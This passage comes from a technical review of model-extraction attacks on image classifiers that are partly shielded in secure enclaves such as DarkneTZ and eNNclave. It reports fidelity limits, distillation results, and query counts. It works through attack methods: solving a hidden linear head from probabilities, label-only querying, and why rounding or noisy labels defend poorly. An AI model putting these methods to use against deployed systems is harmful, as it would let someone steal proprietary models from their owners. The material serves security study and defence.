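| ResNet-200, 10% | 83.5% / 85.0% | 84.8% / 86.4% |
| ResNet-50, 100% | 92.5% / 93.9% | 93.0% / 94.6% |
| ResNet-200, 100% | 93.7% / 95.1% | 94.3% / 96.2% |

A ResNet-200 trained without the victim's outputs had 95.1% fidelity, and training on 1.3 million sets of the victim's scores raised that by only 1.1 percentage points. Most of the agreement comes from both networks classifying inputs correctly. High fidelity is therefore weak evidence of copying unless the experimenters also report the fidelity of a network trained without the victim's outputs.

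The stricter top-one measure allows much more disagreement. With a tenth of the pictures, the best copy's first answer was right 64.5% of the time, even after extra training to guess how far a picture had been rotated. The victim was right 84.2% of the time, so the two could agree on at most 80.3% of pictures.

Jagielski and colleagues copied their victim more closely on CIFAR-10 using MixMatch, a method that also learns from pictures the attacker never sends to the victim. The attacker had all the victim's training pictures but not their labels. With 4,000 queries, the copy reached 94.0% fidelity, compared with 87.4% for ordinary training on the same number of answers. The copy was 93.3% accurate and the victim 95.8%, so they could have agreed on at most 97.5% of the pictures.

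### How far chance in training separates two networks

A network usually starts training from random weights and sees its training examples in random order. The hardware adds a little randomness too, because a GPU may not add numbers in the same order every time. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) explains that the order slightly affects the result of a long sum because computers round each step.

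To measure how much these choices matter, Jagielski and colleagues trained a victim on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten categories, then trained 90 copies on its answers. They used three sets of initial weights and three data orders, including the victim's own, and repeated each combination ten times. The table gives the agreement on ordinary test pictures, on pictures altered to fool the victim, and on random pixels.

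| Inputs | Same initial weights and data order | Same data order only | Same initial weights only | Both different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test pictures | 93.7% | 93.2% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| Altered pictures | 73.6% | 65.4% | 65.3% | 67.1% |
| Random pixels | 65.7% | 60.2% | 59.0% | 60.2% |

On test pictures, an attacker who knew both of the victim's random choices would gain only 0.3 points of fidelity. Jagielski and colleagues attribute the remaining 6.3% disagreement to GPU randomness. They conclude that even an attacker with the victim's exact training set could not exceed about 93.4% fidelity.

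The attribution to the GPU is less certain than the figures. Jagielski and colleagues describe the figures in one place as agreement among the copies and in another as fidelity to the victim. If they measure fidelity to the victim, the GPU is not the only possible cause of the remaining disagreement, because the copies learned from the victim's answers, while the victim presumably learned from the true labels.

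Later work makes it plausible that rounding errors could have such a large effect. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed all other randomness from training and slightly changed one of two identical networks at the start. Changing a single weight was enough to send the two networks to different solutions. The same changes had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training. Kwok and colleagues compared the networks by their weights and internal activations rather than by fidelity, but *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that an early change of size $10^{-7}$ also makes the final networks' predictions disagree.

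The 93.4% figure comes from one dataset and one way of training, so it is not a general ceiling. The MixMatch copy of an SVHN victim reached 97.6%. The Fashion-MNIST networks were about 90% accurate and would have agreed on only 81 to 82% of test pictures if their errors had been independent. They agreed on 93.4%, so they evidently share many mistakes. If a label-only copy of the Fashion-MNIST victim reached 90% fidelity, the missing scores would explain only about 3 of the 10 points of disagreement.

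Chance matters most for unusual pictures. Jagielski and colleagues ranked the test pictures by how typical they were of their class. In the two rankings that tracked agreement best, nearly all 90 copies gave the same answer on roughly the most typical half of the pictures. The copies disagreed mostly on the less typical ones. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues found a similar pattern for pictures that are hard to learn.

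Two copies can also have nearly the same fidelity and still make different predictions for some inputs. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, copied networks that make predictions about people from census data. They then made thousands of variants of each copy by randomly switching off a few of its units. Among the variants with very high fidelity to an income classifier, the most divergent one disagreed with the copy it was made from on 8 to 10% of people.

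Baltz and colleagues also found that at least one variant gave a different answer for between 20% and 100% of people, depending on the task and settings. That share is hard to interpret because it rises with the number of variants, and they made 5,000 at each setting. In the task where it reached 100%, no single variant disagreed with the copy on more than a tiny share of people. They also made the variants by altering one finished copy, so the results don't show how much copies vary when an attacker trains again from scratch.

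### What theory says about deep networks

Jagielski and colleagues also give three theoretical reasons why copying can be hard. The first concerns functional equivalence, the strictest standard for a copy. They construct small networks that output zero everywhere except in one tiny box of inputs. If $k$ input numbers define the box and each can take $p$ values, there are $p^k$ possible boxes, and a query that returns zero rules out only one. For pictures with 256 brightness levels and $k = 10$, the network needs only 30 hidden units, but finding the box can take $256^{10}$ (about $10^{24}$) queries, even if the victim returns logits. A copy that always output zero would still have high fidelity, because it would agree with the victim almost everywhere.

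The second result is that checking whether two networks compute the same function is NP-hard, even given both sets of weights, so no known method is fast in every case. An attacker who had made a functionally equivalent copy might therefore be unable to confirm it.

The third result applies more directly to training a copy. It comes from Das, Gollapudi and colleagues (2019), in *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks*, who studied networks with random weights whose units output only +1 or −1. Take two different inputs and let $c_i$ be the cosine of the angle between their activations after layer $i$, so that 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. On average, one more random layer gives

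$$\mathbb{E}[c_{i+1} \mid c_i] = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(c_i)$$

In a very wide network, the similarity between two inputs that starts at 0.9 falls to about 0.71 after one layer, 0.51 after two and 0.015 after ten. By then, the network's answer for one input is almost no help in predicting its answer for the other, even though the inputs were similar.

This defeats learning methods that use only aggregate statistics, known as statistical-query methods. These methods use averages, over many inputs, of any chosen quantity computed from the input and its label, and each average has a small error. Gradient descent, the standard way to train networks, works roughly this way because each step follows an average over examples. For a random network of depth $h$, the averages that could distinguish it from other networks shrink roughly like $e^{-h/2}$. Detecting an average of size $\varepsilon$ above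 sampling noise takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples, so the number of examples needed grows roughly like $e^h$, ignoring constants in the exponent. *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks* (2020) extends the result to other types of unit.

Networks trained on real data tend to give similar pictures similar answers, whereas random layers give them dissimilar ones. Gradient descent has also already found the trained network's function, or one close to it, from a realistic number of examples. In the experiments, copies of 18-layer and 34-layer image classifiers agree with the originals far more often than chance. Das and colleagues' theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that training can copy every deep network, but it doesn't predict how well training will copy a particular trained one.

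### Students that fail to match their teachers

The clearest evidence that scores alone don't guarantee a faithful copy comes from research on ordinary distillation, where the victim is called the teacher and the copy the student. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) mostly gave the student favorable conditions. It had the teacher's architecture, often trained on the teacher's training pictures, and learned only from the teacher's scores.

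The method worked almost perfectly in one simple case. The teacher was LeNet-5, a small network that was about 85% accurate after training on 200 handwritten digits. A student with the same architecture learned from the teacher's scores on 60,000 digits and up to 698,000 other handwritten characters. The two agreed on more than 99% of test digits, so the student had copied nearly all of the teacher's mistakes.

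Larger networks did much worse. A 56-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 agreed with a student of the same architecture on less than 80% of test pictures, even after Stanton and colleagues added 50,000 computer-generated pictures to the student's training set. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 teacher was 74.8% accurate and its student 75.3%, yet they disagreed on 14.5% of pictures. A network that classifies film reviews disagreed with its student on 13.5% of reviews. Students matched teachers better when the teacher was an average of several networks, but with five networks, agreement on ImageNet was still only 88.4%.

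Stanton and colleagues also compared each teacher with students that had learned from a different teacher. These students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as its own students did. Much of the measured fidelity therefore came from teacher and student both being good at the task, as in the ImageNet attack by Jagielski and colleagues.

The student could in principle have had exactly the teacher's weights, so a lack of capacity does not explain the failures. Making students deeper than the networks in the teacher added at most 2 to 3 points. *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (2026) reports a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where distillation improved some students' accuracy more than others', but agreement with the teacher was about the same for all.

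The choice of training pictures explains some of the gap. Stanton and colleagues split CIFAR-100's training set in two, trained a teacher on one half, and trained students on the same half, the other half or both. Students trained on the half the teacher hadn't seen matched it more closely than students trained on the teacher's own half. Training on both halves worked best, but agreement still reached only about 85%. In a separate test with a five-network teacher, the best way of altering and mixing the pictures gave 86% agreement, compared with 84.5% for simple crops and flips at the same temperature. Random noise and unrelated pictures reduced fidelity.

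They attributed the disagreement mainly to training failing to find the right weights. A 20-layer student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of the pictures it was trained on. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 raised this to just 83%. The student needs varied pictures to learn how the teacher behaves beyond the training data, but more variety can worsen the problem by making it harder to match all the teacher's answers.

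They tested this diagnosis by changing where the student started. With $\theta_t$ for the teacher's final weights and $\theta_r$ for random weights, the student began at

$$\theta_s = \lambda\,\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_r$$

Training still ended at a poor solution when $\lambda$ was 0.25 or below, but reached nearly 100% agreement on the training pictures at 0.375. Giving the student only the teacher's initial random weights did not improve test agreement, which was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% for a fresh random start. These results are strong evidence that optimisation was the main obstacle for that network, though the success with LeNet-5 shows that the obstacle depends on the network and the task.

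### What later work changed

Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of data available to the student in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* and confirmed that students fall short of their teachers, with fidelity never reaching 100%. The students whose fidelity improved most compared with training on true labels also gained the most accuracy. Stanton and colleagues, by contrast, had found that higher fidelity could mean lower accuracy when teacher and student had the same architecture.

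Training on the teacher's scores instead of true labels improved accuracy most when data were scarce. With a tenth of CIFAR-100's training set, students trained on true labels reached 35.4% accuracy, and those trained on the teacher's scores reached 60.8%. With the full set, the figures were 74.4% and 76.5%. When Lanzillotta and colleagues replaced the teacher's scores with its hard labels, the gains shrank, especially with little data. An attacker often has fewer queries than the victim had training examples, so the results with scarce data are more relevant to copying.

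Scores also seem to reduce the effect of chance. In the same experiments on CIFAR-10, students trained on scores developed similar internal features despite different random starting weights, while students trained on true labels were less alike. This suggests that chance separates label-only copies more than score-trained ones, although Lanzillotta and colleagues did not test that directly. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) reports a similar result in particle physics. Across 30 teacher-student pairs, distillation cut the average difference between their probabilities by more than half, and two students with different architectures made almost the same predictions. However, one student with only a thousand weights came no closer to its teacher.

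In language models, performing well is only weakly linked to matching the teacher. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. Agreement on final answers reached 94.5% on one set of simple arithmetic problems, but students that agreed more with their teachers tended to perform worse on that set, and strong students sometimes succeeded by departing from the teacher.

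### Retraining only a small block

Nearly all these experiments trained the whole copy. An attacker on a partly shielded network can instead keep the exposed layers fixed and train only the shielded block. The copy and the victim then compute the same boundary activations for every input, apart from rounding, so randomness in training cannot make the exposed layers differ. The attacker also has to copy the running averages that some networks store in their normalisation layers. Stanton and colleagues found that two networks with identical weights could give different answers because those averages differed.

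If the shielded block is a single linear layer, the optimisation problem disappears too. Let $a = g(x)$ be the boundary activations. The victim's logits are

$$z = Wa + b$$

where $W$ and $b$ are the hidden weights. If the enclave returned logits and $a$ contained 512 numbers, 513 queries with sufficiently varied activations would determine $W$ and $b$ exactly. Full probabilities are nearly as good, because they reveal the differences between logits, which are enough to reproduce every label and probability. An attacker can also use ordinary training, because the loss for a linear layer has no poor local solutions in which training could get stuck.

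*Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) uses this kind of calculation, recovering a linear student from its teacher's logits by matrix algebra. Jagielski and colleagues also showed that knowing the earlier layer helps. They first calculated the weights of a small two-layer network directly, but a few errors left the copy with 80% fidelity. When they kept the calculated first-layer weights fixed and trained the remaining parameters on the victim's logits, fidelity rose to 99.75%.

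For a linear block, then, a score-trained copy can come close to perfect agreement, and almost all of a label-only copy's shortfall is due to the labels and the choice of queries. Each label $c$ supplies only a set of inequalities:

$$w_c \cdot a + b_c > w_j \cdot a + b_j \quad \text{for every other class } j$$

The victim's own layer satisfies all these inequalities and so fits every answer the attacker has collected, but many other layers usually do too. These layers differ near boundaries where the attacker has few queries, and on unusual inputs whose activations vary in ways the queries did not cover. The random start and data order can still affect which of these layers training produces, but with more queries, fewer layers fit.

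The particular sample of queries therefore still matters. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) compared ways to reduce disagreement between models trained on different samples of the same data. Methods that resampled the training data consistently reduced disagreement, but averaging several models or sets of weights did not.

If the hidden block has several non-linear layers, some of the optimisation problem returns, along with the effects of initial weights and data order. The hardness result for deep random networks matters little here, because only the depth of the hidden block counts. If the victim's developers adapted a public model, its weights may give the attacker a better starting point than random ones. Sharing a random start did not help the student networks in Stanton and colleagues' study, but Kwok and colleagues found that pre-trained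 networks are far less sensitive to small changes than randomly initialised ones. If the developers' own training moved the hidden weights only slightly, the copy may also start close enough to the victim to reach the same solution.

That advantage is less certain for language models. When Kwok and colleagues adapted versions of BERT to five new tasks, the version with the most pre-training was the most sensitive on two of them.

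## A private classification head on a public network

If the hidden block is a single linear layer, an attacker can solve for it from full scores but can only narrow down the possibilities from labels. Schlögl and Böhme (2020) proposed a design close to this case in *eNNclave*. A developer takes a public pre-trained network, keeps its early layers as published, and trains only a new head, the final layers, on private data. The head runs inside an Intel SGX enclave. The exposed layers contain nothing private, so the whole secret is a fairly small classifier whose inputs the attacker can compute.

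### How eNNclave works

Like DarkneTZ, eNNclave relies on early layers being general and late ones specific to the task. DarkneTZ shields the last layers of a network whose developers may have trained every layer on private data, but with eNNclave, developers freeze the early layers before training on private data.

The main example is VGG-16, a standard image network, adapted to recognise 67 kinds of indoor scene. A tool cuts the network at a chosen layer, generates enclave code for everything after the cut, and encrypts the hidden weights. When the app runs, the public layers process the picture and pass their activations to the enclave. One prediction took 1.3 seconds, compared with 0.07 seconds without protection and about 125 seconds with nearly the whole network in the enclave. Starting the enclave took 0.78 of the 1.3 seconds, but an app has to start it only once, so a running enclave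 can make about two predictions a second.

Schlögl and Böhme had two uses in mind. A company could install face recognition on its laptops without exposing its employees' faces to a thief, and a security firm could let customers filter their own email without revealing its spam classifier. In both cases the attacker knows the architecture and controls everything outside the enclave. The threat model excludes side channels, such as the enclave's timing. The attacker succeeds if they learn the hidden weights faster than repeated black-box queries would allow.

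### Whether the attacker gains more than black-box access

Schlögl and Böhme state that running the classifier on the customer's machine gives an attacker no more than black-box access. This is true of the exposed weights, which anyone could have downloaded, but eNNclave also reveals which public network the developers started from. An attacker would have to guess this if the whole network were shielded.

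The attacker can also send the enclave feature values of their own choosing. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) distinguish direct queries, which set a classifier's features freely, from indirect ones, which pass through a feature extractor first. A fully shielded network allows only indirect queries. These are more awkward for an attack that picks points in feature space. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018) point out in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* that such an attack is sound only if some real input produces those points. An attacker on eNNclave does not need to find such an input. Schlögl and Böhme did not measure how much any of this helps, and they left black-box attacks on partly known models to future work.

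Schlögl and Böhme describe a black box that returns a class label, but their published sample code copies the last layer's raw output back to the caller. A developer who wants label-only protection would have to add a step inside the enclave that picks the top class. Because the model runs offline, the owner also can no longer count queries on a server. Schlögl and Böhme suggest that a tamper-proof counter could restore a limit on queries, but their prototype does not include one.

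### Solving for a linear head from probabilities

Suppose the head is one linear layer with $d$ features and $K$ classes. Class $c$ has a weight vector $w_c$ and a bias $b_c$, and softmax turns the logits $w_c \cdot a + b_c$ into probabilities $p_c$. Dividing one probability by another cancels softmax's denominator, and taking the logarithm leaves a linear equation:

$$\log\frac{p_c}{p_K} = (w_c - w_K)\cdot a + (b_c - b_K), \qquad c = 1, \dots, K-1$$

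The attacker knows the left side and the activations $a$. For each class $c \neq K$, there are $d+1$ unknowns: the $d$ entries of $w_c - w_K$ and the number $b_c - b_K$. Each query gives one equation per class, $K-1$ in all, so $d+1$ queries are enough to find all the unknowns if their activation vectors are affinely independent.

VGG-16's last block has 512 channels, and averaging each channel over the image gives $d = 512$ features. With ten classes, the attacker needs 513 queries to find $9 \times 513 = 4{,}617$ unknowns. If the attacker can query the head directly, sending all zeros reveals the differences between biases, and setting one feature to 1 at a time then reveals the differences between weights.

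The attacker recovers only the differences between classes' weights and biases, because adding the same vector to every $w_c$, and the same number to every $b_c$, shifts all the logits equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Tramèr and colleagues showed that such attacks work in practice. They copied two-class linear classifiers with $d+1$ queries each, an average of 41, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. For more classes they used $K(d+1)$ queries, an average of 260, again with perfect agreement. They treated the multiclass equations as non-linear and solved them by minimising a loss. Taking logarithms makes the equations linear for a softmax classifier, so $d+1$ exact answers would be enough. In an attack on Amazon's prediction service, they copied their own ten-class digit classifier with 650 queries, which took 70 seconds and cost seven cents.

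An attacker can also copy a model closely with fewer equations than unknown weights. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a classifier of 40 people's faces that had 412,160 unknown weights, using a tenth as many equations. The copy's probabilities differed from the original's by only around 0.001.

Ordinary distillation reaches the same answer as solving the equations. Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, studied a two-class linear student without a bias term that starts from zero weights and learns from a linear teacher's probabilities. They proved that gradient descent with very small steps recovers the teacher's weights exactly from at least $d$ examples. With fewer, the student finds the part of the teacher's weight vector that lies in the space the examples span. Each further example reduces the angle between the student's weights and the teacher's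 or leaves it unchanged. They note that training on hard labels gives no such guarantee, and that standard error bounds for it become useful only with far more than $d$ examples.

Rounding the probabilities does little to stop this. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on their multiclass attacks. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attacks, but they still did far better than attacks that used only labels.

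### What labels leave out

A label from a ten-class head carries at most $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. Determining 4,617 unknowns to 16 bits each takes about 74,000 bits, so the attacker needs at least 22,000 labels, or 43 times as many queries as with exact probabilities. Reaching that minimum would require all ten labels to be equally likely at every query. If the attacker searches along a boundary between two classes, each label gives at most one bit, and the minimum rises to about 74,000 labels.

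These figures are lower bounds for recovering the weights precisely, but a copy can reproduce the victim's labels with much less precise weights. If a two-class head has no bias and its input features point equally often in every direction, the victim and the copy disagree on a fraction $\theta/\pi$ of inputs, where $\theta$ is the angle between their weight vectors. A fidelity of 99% therefore allows an angle of 1.8 degrees, or an error of about 3% in the weights, which requires about 5 bits per weight instead of 16. Real inputs may allow even larger errors. Tramèr and colleagues' copies of multiclass classifiers agreed with the victims more often on test data than on random inputs, which suggests that most real examples lie far from the decision boundaries.

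As with a whole network, a thief cannot learn the head's overall scale from any number of labels, because multiplying all its weights and biases by the same positive number $s$ changes none of its labels, even on inputs that no picture could produce. It does change the probabilities. With $s = 2$, logits of (2, 1, 0) become (4, 2, 0), and the probabilities go from 67%, 24% and 9% to 87%, 12% and 2%. A copy can therefore match every label and still be far too confident, or not confident enough, which matters if the thief wants to use the scores, for example to reject a face when the best match is weak.

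An attacker with some correctly labelled pictures can guess the scale by choosing $s$ so that the copy's confidence matches its accuracy. This makes the copy's scores useful, but it recovers the victim's confidence only if the victim's confidence also matches its own accuracy.

### How many labels a linear classifier takes

The number of labels an attacker needs depends mostly on whether they can choose the inputs. With a single feature, a two-class linear classifier is a threshold on a line. An attacker with random points needs roughly $1/\varepsilon$ labels to locate the threshold to within an error $\varepsilon$, because one of the points has to land that close. For an error of 1%, that is about 100 labels. An attacker who can choose the points needs seven, using the same repeated halving that finds a boundary between two pictures.

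The same contrast holds with $d$ features. *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (2012) gives the number of random examples needed as proportional to $d/\varepsilon$ for inputs spread evenly through a ball, ignoring a small term for the chance of failure. With 512 features and an error of 1%, $d/\varepsilon$ is about 51,000, and cutting the error tenfold takes ten times as many labels. With well-chosen inputs, the number of labels needed grows like $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so the same cut adds only a fixed number.

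Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested the second approach on a two-class classifier of handwritten digits with 64 features. After each label, their program estimated which weight vectors still fitted all the answers, then generated a query to rule out as many of them as possible. It needed 900 labels to bring the copy's weight vector within $10^{-4}$ of the victim's, with both scaled to length 1. If inputs were evenly spread, such a copy would disagree with its victim on about three in 100,000. At the same rate of 14 labels per feature, copying a two-class head with 512 features would take about 7,200 labels, whereas 513 exact probabilities would be enough.

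Adding noise to the labels is a weak defence. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues flipped each label with a probability of 40%, enough to make an app useless, a noise-tolerant attack still reached the same precision with 36,546 queries. Noise that varies with the input defeated the attacks that generate their own queries, but a simpler attack that learned from random inputs still worked.

Rare classes take more labels to copy. Suppose the smaller of two classes covers a fraction $p$ of inputs, as when a face classifier decides whether a picture shows one particular employee. The attacker needs about $1/p$ random queries to see a single example of that class. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025), in *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*, proved that choosing which examples to label from an existing pool then hardly helps, assuming Gaussian features. In high dimensions any two examples are almost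 at right angles, so finding one member of the rare class barely helps to find the next. The attacker has to find about $d$ of them, which takes around $d/p$ labels, ignoring logarithmic factors. With $d = 512$ features and a class that covers one face in 500, that is about 256,000 labels.

An attacker who can choose the query points freely needs far fewer labels. Diakonikolas and colleagues give a method that uses roughly $1/p$ labels to find the rare class and then a number proportional to $d$, again ignoring logarithmic factors. If the attacker already has a few examples of the rare class, such as photographs of the employee, almost none of the first $1/p$ labels are needed.

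An attacker who can write activations directly can also query points very far from the origin. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that such queries quickly find examples of the small class when the labels contain no noise. The bias hardly matters at these points, so each class covers about half of all directions. Noisy labels would prevent this, but an enclave normally gives consistent answers. The enclave could still block the crudest version of the attack by refusing activations outside the normal range.

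### Heads with several layers

Tramèr and colleagues copied the same kinds of classifier from probabilities and from labels. The table gives the average number of queries and how often the copies agreed with the originals on test inputs. The networks had one hidden layer of 20 units.

| Victim | Queries and agreement from probabilities | Queries and agreement from labels |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, two classes | 41, 100% | 827, over 99% |
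| Linear, three or more classes | 260, 100% | 26,000, over 99.9% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 5,410, over 99.9% | 108,200, 99.2% |

For the linear classifiers, adaptive retraining gave the best label-only results at these budgets. In this method, the attacker trains a copy on some labels, queries the points where the copy is least certain, and trains it again. For two classes, an older attack by Lowd and Meek, which finds points on the decision boundary by repeated halving, was more precise but needed about 2,050 labels.

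The multiclass row understates the advantage of probabilities, because Tramèr and colleagues queried more sets of them than the logarithm trick requires. Copying their digit classifier took up to 65,000 labels, but 65 exact sets of probabilities would in principle be enough to determine it.

One hidden layer is enough to break the simple derivation. If the head first computes $r(Va + e)$, where $r$ is the ReLU function and $V$ and $e$ are hidden too, then

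$$\log\frac{p_c}{p_K} = (w_c - w_K)\cdot r(Va + e) + (b_c - b_K)$$

The unknowns in $w$ now multiply the unknowns in $V$, and $r$ switches some units off depending on the input. The attacker can no longer solve linear equations and has to fit the head by training, which can stop at a poor solution. With five sets of probabilities for each unknown weight, Tramèr and colleagues still reached over 99.9% agreement. Label-only attacks are hurt more because the boundaries now bend wherever a hidden unit switches on or off, so points on one piece of a boundary give little information about the next. At the query budgets Tramèr and colleagues tried, choosing queries near the boundaries of these networks worked hardly any better than choosing them at random.

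The real eNNclave head for indoor scenes is much larger than anything in the table. It has three dense layers and about 5 million weights, whereas a single linear layer for the same 67 classes would have about 34,000 unknowns. A label for one of 67 classes carries at most 6.1 bits, so determining 5 million weights to 16 bits each would take at least 13 million labels. At the prototype's 0.46 seconds per pass through the head, 13 million labels would take about 70 days. Copying the head's behaviour could take far fewer labels, as it does for a linear head, but there is no simple formula for how many. The argument about scale still applies, because multiplying only the last layer's weights and biases by $s$ leaves every label unchanged.

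Scores probably keep an advantage over labels even when hidden layers are wide. *Knowledge Distillation in Wide Neural Networks* (2020) treats very wide networks as approximately linear models on fixed features. In its experiments, the student's disagreement with the teacher fell as a power of the number of examples, and fell faster when the student learned from scores alone.

### How much accuracy a public network costs

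A head with several layers is harder to copy and may also be the reason the design is accurate. Published measurements of eNNclave's accuracy differ widely. Schlögl and Böhme compared networks with frozen early layers to the same networks with all layers trainable. For indoor scenes, freezing lowered accuracy from 59.7% to 57.1% when the public network had been trained on ImageNet, and from 62.9% to 60.1% when it had been trained on Places, a collection of scene pictures. For a classifier that predicts star ratings from CD reviews, accuracy fell from 48.5% to 47.0%. This last result is very uncertain because the test set had only 200 reviews, so the drop amounts to three reviews.

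Zhang and colleagues built their own version and reported an average drop of 34%. They do not say whether this is in percentage points or relative to the original accuracy, and they give no figures for individual networks. The two tests differ in several ways.

| | Schlögl and Böhme | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Private part | All the dense layers | The last layer only |
| Tasks | Indoor scenes, reviews | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, two other image sets |
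| Accuracy with all layers trained | 49–63% | 56–95% |
| Reported loss | 1.5–2.8 points | 34% on average |

The size of the private part is the most obvious explanation. A single linear layer can only reweight the public features, while several dense layers can build new ones from them. The tasks could also matter. Schlögl and Böhme trained on 5,360 pictures of scenes, which may be too few for adjusting the early layers to help much. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, all tiny, and layers trained on large photographs may need to adapt to them. Neither paper varied these factors separately, so how much each contributes is unknown.

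The 34% figure is also inconsistent with another of Zhang and colleagues' numbers. They describe it as about ten times the loss of their own design, but elsewhere they give that loss as 0.34%, a hundredth of 34%. *TEESlice* (2024), a later version of the work, repeats both figures. The decimal point may be misplaced, since a drop of 3.4% would fit the "ten times" and would be close to what Schlögl and Böhme found. But Zhang and colleagues thought the loss serious enough to exclude eNNclave from their attack experiments, which fits 34% better.

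That exclusion leaves them with no fidelity figure for this design, and Schlögl and Böhme ran no copying attacks, so neither paper shows how closely a label-trained copy reproduces a private head on a public network. The nearest measurements come from Tramèr and colleagues, whose victim models used at most 112 features, drawn from survey answers, digit pictures and similar data rather than from a deep network. A direct test would also need a comparison head that the attacker trains on the same public features without querying the victim, to show how much of the fidelity comes from the victim's labels.

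## Image classifiers with only the last layer shielded

Anyone can download the exposed layers of an eNNclave network, so reading them off the device reveals nothing private. DarkneTZ reveals much more, because private training may have shaped its exposed layers as well as its shielded ones.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much this helps a thief in a benchmark of five ways to shield part of a network, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. For DarkneTZ, one of the five, they put only the final classification layer in the enclave and assumed that it returns only a label. The hidden block is then close to the linear head discussed above.

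### How the attack works

The attacker starts from a matching public model and inserts every victim weight they can read, so the copy lacks only the victim's last layer. They then train the copy on the victim's labels with the Knockoff Nets code. Zhang and colleagues do not mention holding the exposed layers fixed during this training, which would keep those layers identical to the victim's.

The query budget is under 1% of the number of training examples, which means fewer than 500 pictures for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It is fewer than 198 for UTKFace, a set of face photographs that the networks sort into four racial groups, which has 19,800 training pictures. It is fewer than 50 for STL10, which covers ten kinds of animal and vehicle and has 5,000 labelled training pictures in its standard split.

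The victim models are AlexNet, ResNet-18, ResNet-34, VGG-16 and VGG-19. Zhang and colleagues compare each attack with two others. In the first, the fully shielded baseline, the attacker knows which public model the developers started from but can't read any of the victim's weights. In the second, the victim is unshielded, so the attacker can read all its weights.

### How closely the copies match

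The table gives each copy's fidelity, with its accuracy in brackets. The last three rows average over the five networks.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL10 | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 83.6% (77.2%) | 52.5% (41.6%) | 89.8% (75.2%) | 95.6% (88.7%) |
| ResNet18 | 89.0% (87.6%) | 75.7% (70.1%) | 93.1% (86.0%) | 92.5% (85.7%) |
| ResNet34 | 89.2% (86.3%) | 81.2% (73.6%) | 93.8% (86.7%) | 95.2% (87.8%) |
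| VGG16 | 91.6% (87.8%) | 73.5% (63.7%) | 96.4% (89.2%) | 95.0% (87.6%) |
| VGG19 | 94.0% (90.3%) | 76.1% (64.3%) | 97.4% (89.3%) | 96.2% (90.5%) |
| Mean, last layer shielded | 89.5% (85.8%) | 71.8% (62.7%) | 94.1% (85.3%) | 94.9% (88.1%) |
| Mean, nothing shielded | 99.3% (91.2%) | 94.9% (72.6%) | 99.3% (86.4%) | 98.4% (90.1%) |
| Mean, fully shielded | 16.5% (16.4%) | 13.4% (13.0%) | 19.5% (19.3%) | 46.3% (46.4%) |

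Across all 20 combinations, the copies agreed with the networks they imitated on 87.6% of test pictures, compared with 23.9% for the fully shielded baseline. Agreement ranged from 52.5% for AlexNet on CIFAR-100 to 97.4% for VGG19 on STL10. That VGG19 copy was 89.3% accurate, 0.3 percentage points below the unshielded network.

These are high figures for so few labels. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues' best copies of whole networks, made from 50,000 labels, reached 72.4% fidelity on CIFAR-10 and 34.6% on CIFAR-100. An attacker who could read every layer but the last did much better with a hundredth as many labels. The ResNet34 copy matched its CIFAR-100 victim slightly better than Stanton and colleagues' 56-layer student matched its teacher, although that student had full scores and the whole training set. The two experiments used different networks, so the comparison is loose, but reading the victim's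 layers seems to help more than seeing its scores.

The copies also repeated many of their victims' mistakes. On STL10, they did so on at least 8.8% of images (fidelity minus the copy's accuracy). The unshielded networks were wrong on 13.6%, so the copies repeated at least about two thirds of the errors. The minimum is similar for UTKFace, about 40% of the errors on CIFAR-10 and about a third on CIFAR-100. Some shared mistakes could come from learning the same task, but the copies also share nearly all their layers with their victims.

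The private training explains why so few labels are enough. As Zhang and colleagues point out, it changes all the weights, including those the attacker can read. By the time a picture reaches the last layer, the earlier layers have probably moved it close to other pictures of its class and away from the rest. The last layer only has to separate groups that are already fairly distinct, and a handful of labelled examples shows roughly where each group lies.

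The benchmark doesn't measure how much the victim's labels helped the attacker. An attacker who already has 500 correctly labelled pictures could train the missing layer on those without querying the enclave. That copy might be nearly as good as one trained on the victim's labels. If so, the attack would succeed mainly because of the exposed layers, and restricting the enclave's output would do little to prevent it.

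### Why CIFAR-100 is harder

The copies did much worse on CIFAR-100 than on the other datasets. One reason is that 500 queries return about 50 labels per class for CIFAR-10 but only five for CIFAR-100. If the pictures are a random sample, about 12 of the 100 classes get two labels or fewer. With 512 input features, the final layer also has ten times as many weights and biases to learn, 51,300 instead of 5,130.

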